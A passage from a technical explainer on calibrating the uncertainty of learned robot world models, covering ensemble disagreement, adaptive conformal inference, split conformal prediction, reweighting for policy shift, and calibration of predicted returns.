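The released model's training data may also have included all ten episodes. For models that Singh trained without the test episodes, average coverage at 100 steps was 67%, very close to the 68% target. But only 72 of 180 checks, each on one withheld episode or segment at one forecast length, came close enough to that target. Average coverage can be correct even when the ranges are too wide for some episodes and too narrow for others.

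Rescaling also leaves the ranking within each step unchanged, because it multiplies every spread by the same number. If ranking by spread orders the errors only about as well as chance, or the models agree on a wrong prediction, rescaling won't correct the problem.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

A real observation can reveal an error that all the models share. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, the mismatch between the predicted and the real image more than doubled on the slippery floor. After the largest shove, an alarm based on this mismatch went off in 85% of episodes, compared with 6% for an alarm based on disagreement.

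Cao and Bansal use the model's prediction errors to adjust a robot's caution while it runs. At each step, they measure the distance between the predicted state and the state inferred from the new observation. They then set a range around the next prediction, wide enough to contain a chosen share of the earlier errors. They judge the planned action by the most dangerous state in that range, and if that state is too dangerous, a backup policy takes over.

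The method, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the range after every step. Let α be the share of misses we are willing to accept, and let aₜ be the working value that sets the range at step t. The range at that step is the quantile 1 − aₜ of the earlier errors. The update is

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + η(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the real state fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and η = 0.05. A miss therefore lowers a by 0.04, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.01. The value stays level on average when there is one miss for every four hits, which is the intended 20%.

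After T steps, the actual share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α, 1−α) + η)/(Tη)

With these settings, that is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. This holds even if the environment changes, but only if the range can grow without limit. Cao and Bansal cap the range because distant internal states may not correspond to anything physically possible. With the cap, their guarantee also requires the new trajectory to resemble the ones they used to choose it.

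The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the model received delayed images, the method rescued twice as many of the attempts that would otherwise have failed as the best competing method did. In simulations with a deliberate mismatch between the model and the observations, it completed the task more often than any other method. The method based on disagreement had fewer failures because it stopped the arm so often.

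These methods need a policy that is already running. They can show early in a real trial that a model is wrong, but they can't correct an estimate made before the trial. When only a log is available, the nearest substitute is to measure errors on held-out episodes.

### Calibration for a different policy

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on withheld data to put a range around its predictions, without assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) reviews the most common version, split conformal prediction. Suppose we withhold 99 transitions from training and sort the model's errors on them from smallest to largest. If the next transition comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th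 error on the list. The 90th error becomes the radius of the range.

Covering a whole rollout requires more data. To cover all 50 steps at once with 90% probability, a simple method allows each step a miss rate of 0.1/50, or 0.2%. This takes at least 499 held-out examples for each step, and the ranges can become very wide. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* therefore calibrates the whole trajectory together, which gives tighter ranges.

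The more serious difficulty is that the new policy's transitions don't come from the same distribution as the logged ones. Suppose 80% of the logged moves are slow, with errors of at most 1 centimetre, and 20% are fast, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 4 centimetres. A radius of 2 centimetres covers every slow move and half of the fast ones, or 90% in total. If a new policy makes 80% of its moves fast, the same radius covers only 20% + 40% = 60% of its moves, although neither the model nor the robot has changed.

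Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect with a released world model and 192 recorded transitions of a real robot arm. They drew calibration samples that favoured small movements and test samples that favoured large ones, where the model's errors tended to be larger. As they made the two samples more different, the share of errors inside ranges meant to contain 90% of them fell from 90% to 82%, 69% and finally 55%.

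Their remedy is to weight each withheld error by the probability of its state and action under the new policy divided by the probability under the old one. In the example above, slow moves get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and fast moves get 0.8/0.2 = 4. The radius then rises to 3.5 centimetres, which covers 90% of the new policy's moves. In the experiment, weighting restored coverage to about 91%, even with weights estimated by a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart.

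As with reweighting whole episodes, a few transitions can end up with most of the weight. At the largest shift, 500 calibration samples were equivalent to only about 73 equally weighted ones. Capping each weight at 5 made better use of the samples but reduced coverage to 84%.

The guarantee covers one step at a time and requires the environment's dynamics to stay the same. It also fails for states and actions that are absent from the log, so no weight can calibrate a model on the southern floor. To calculate the weights for later steps, we need to know which states the new policy will visit in the real environment. Before a trial, we would have to predict those states with the model whose errors we are trying to measure.

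### From steps to returns

None of these studies compares the spread of a policy's returns across several models with the gap between its predicted and real returns. They mostly test disagreement about single steps, or about states within a rollout. Their results don't apply directly to returns, because a large prediction error may have no effect on the reward and a small one may end the episode.

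Some causes of poor calibration in step predictions also affect returns. If models share layers that discard a sign of slipping, they will probably all miss the effect of slipping on the return. If their simulations all drift towards familiar, rewarding states, their returns can be similar and too high. If every model learned from a dry floor, a wet floor will not make their returns spread further apart. In each case, close agreement between the returns would be misleading, but we cannot tell how misleading from the poor calibration of steps.

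Calibrating the return itself is one way around the problem. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) builds intervals for a policy's return from a few steps of rewards plus an estimate of the return after those steps, so it does not need complete episodes. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of large amounts of data, and the best number of steps is still an open question.

We could also apply split conformal prediction to whole policies. Suppose we know the real returns of 19 policies. For each one, we divide the size of its return gap by its return-level disagreement, then sort the 19 ratios from smallest to largest. If a 20th policy comes from the same source as the others, its ratio has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 18th on the list. Multiplying that 18th ratio by the new policy's return-level disagreement bounds its return gap, which gives a range for its real return.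 If the new policy was trained in the models, the other 19 would have to be trained and selected in the same way to count as coming from the same source, and all 19 would have to be run in the real environment.
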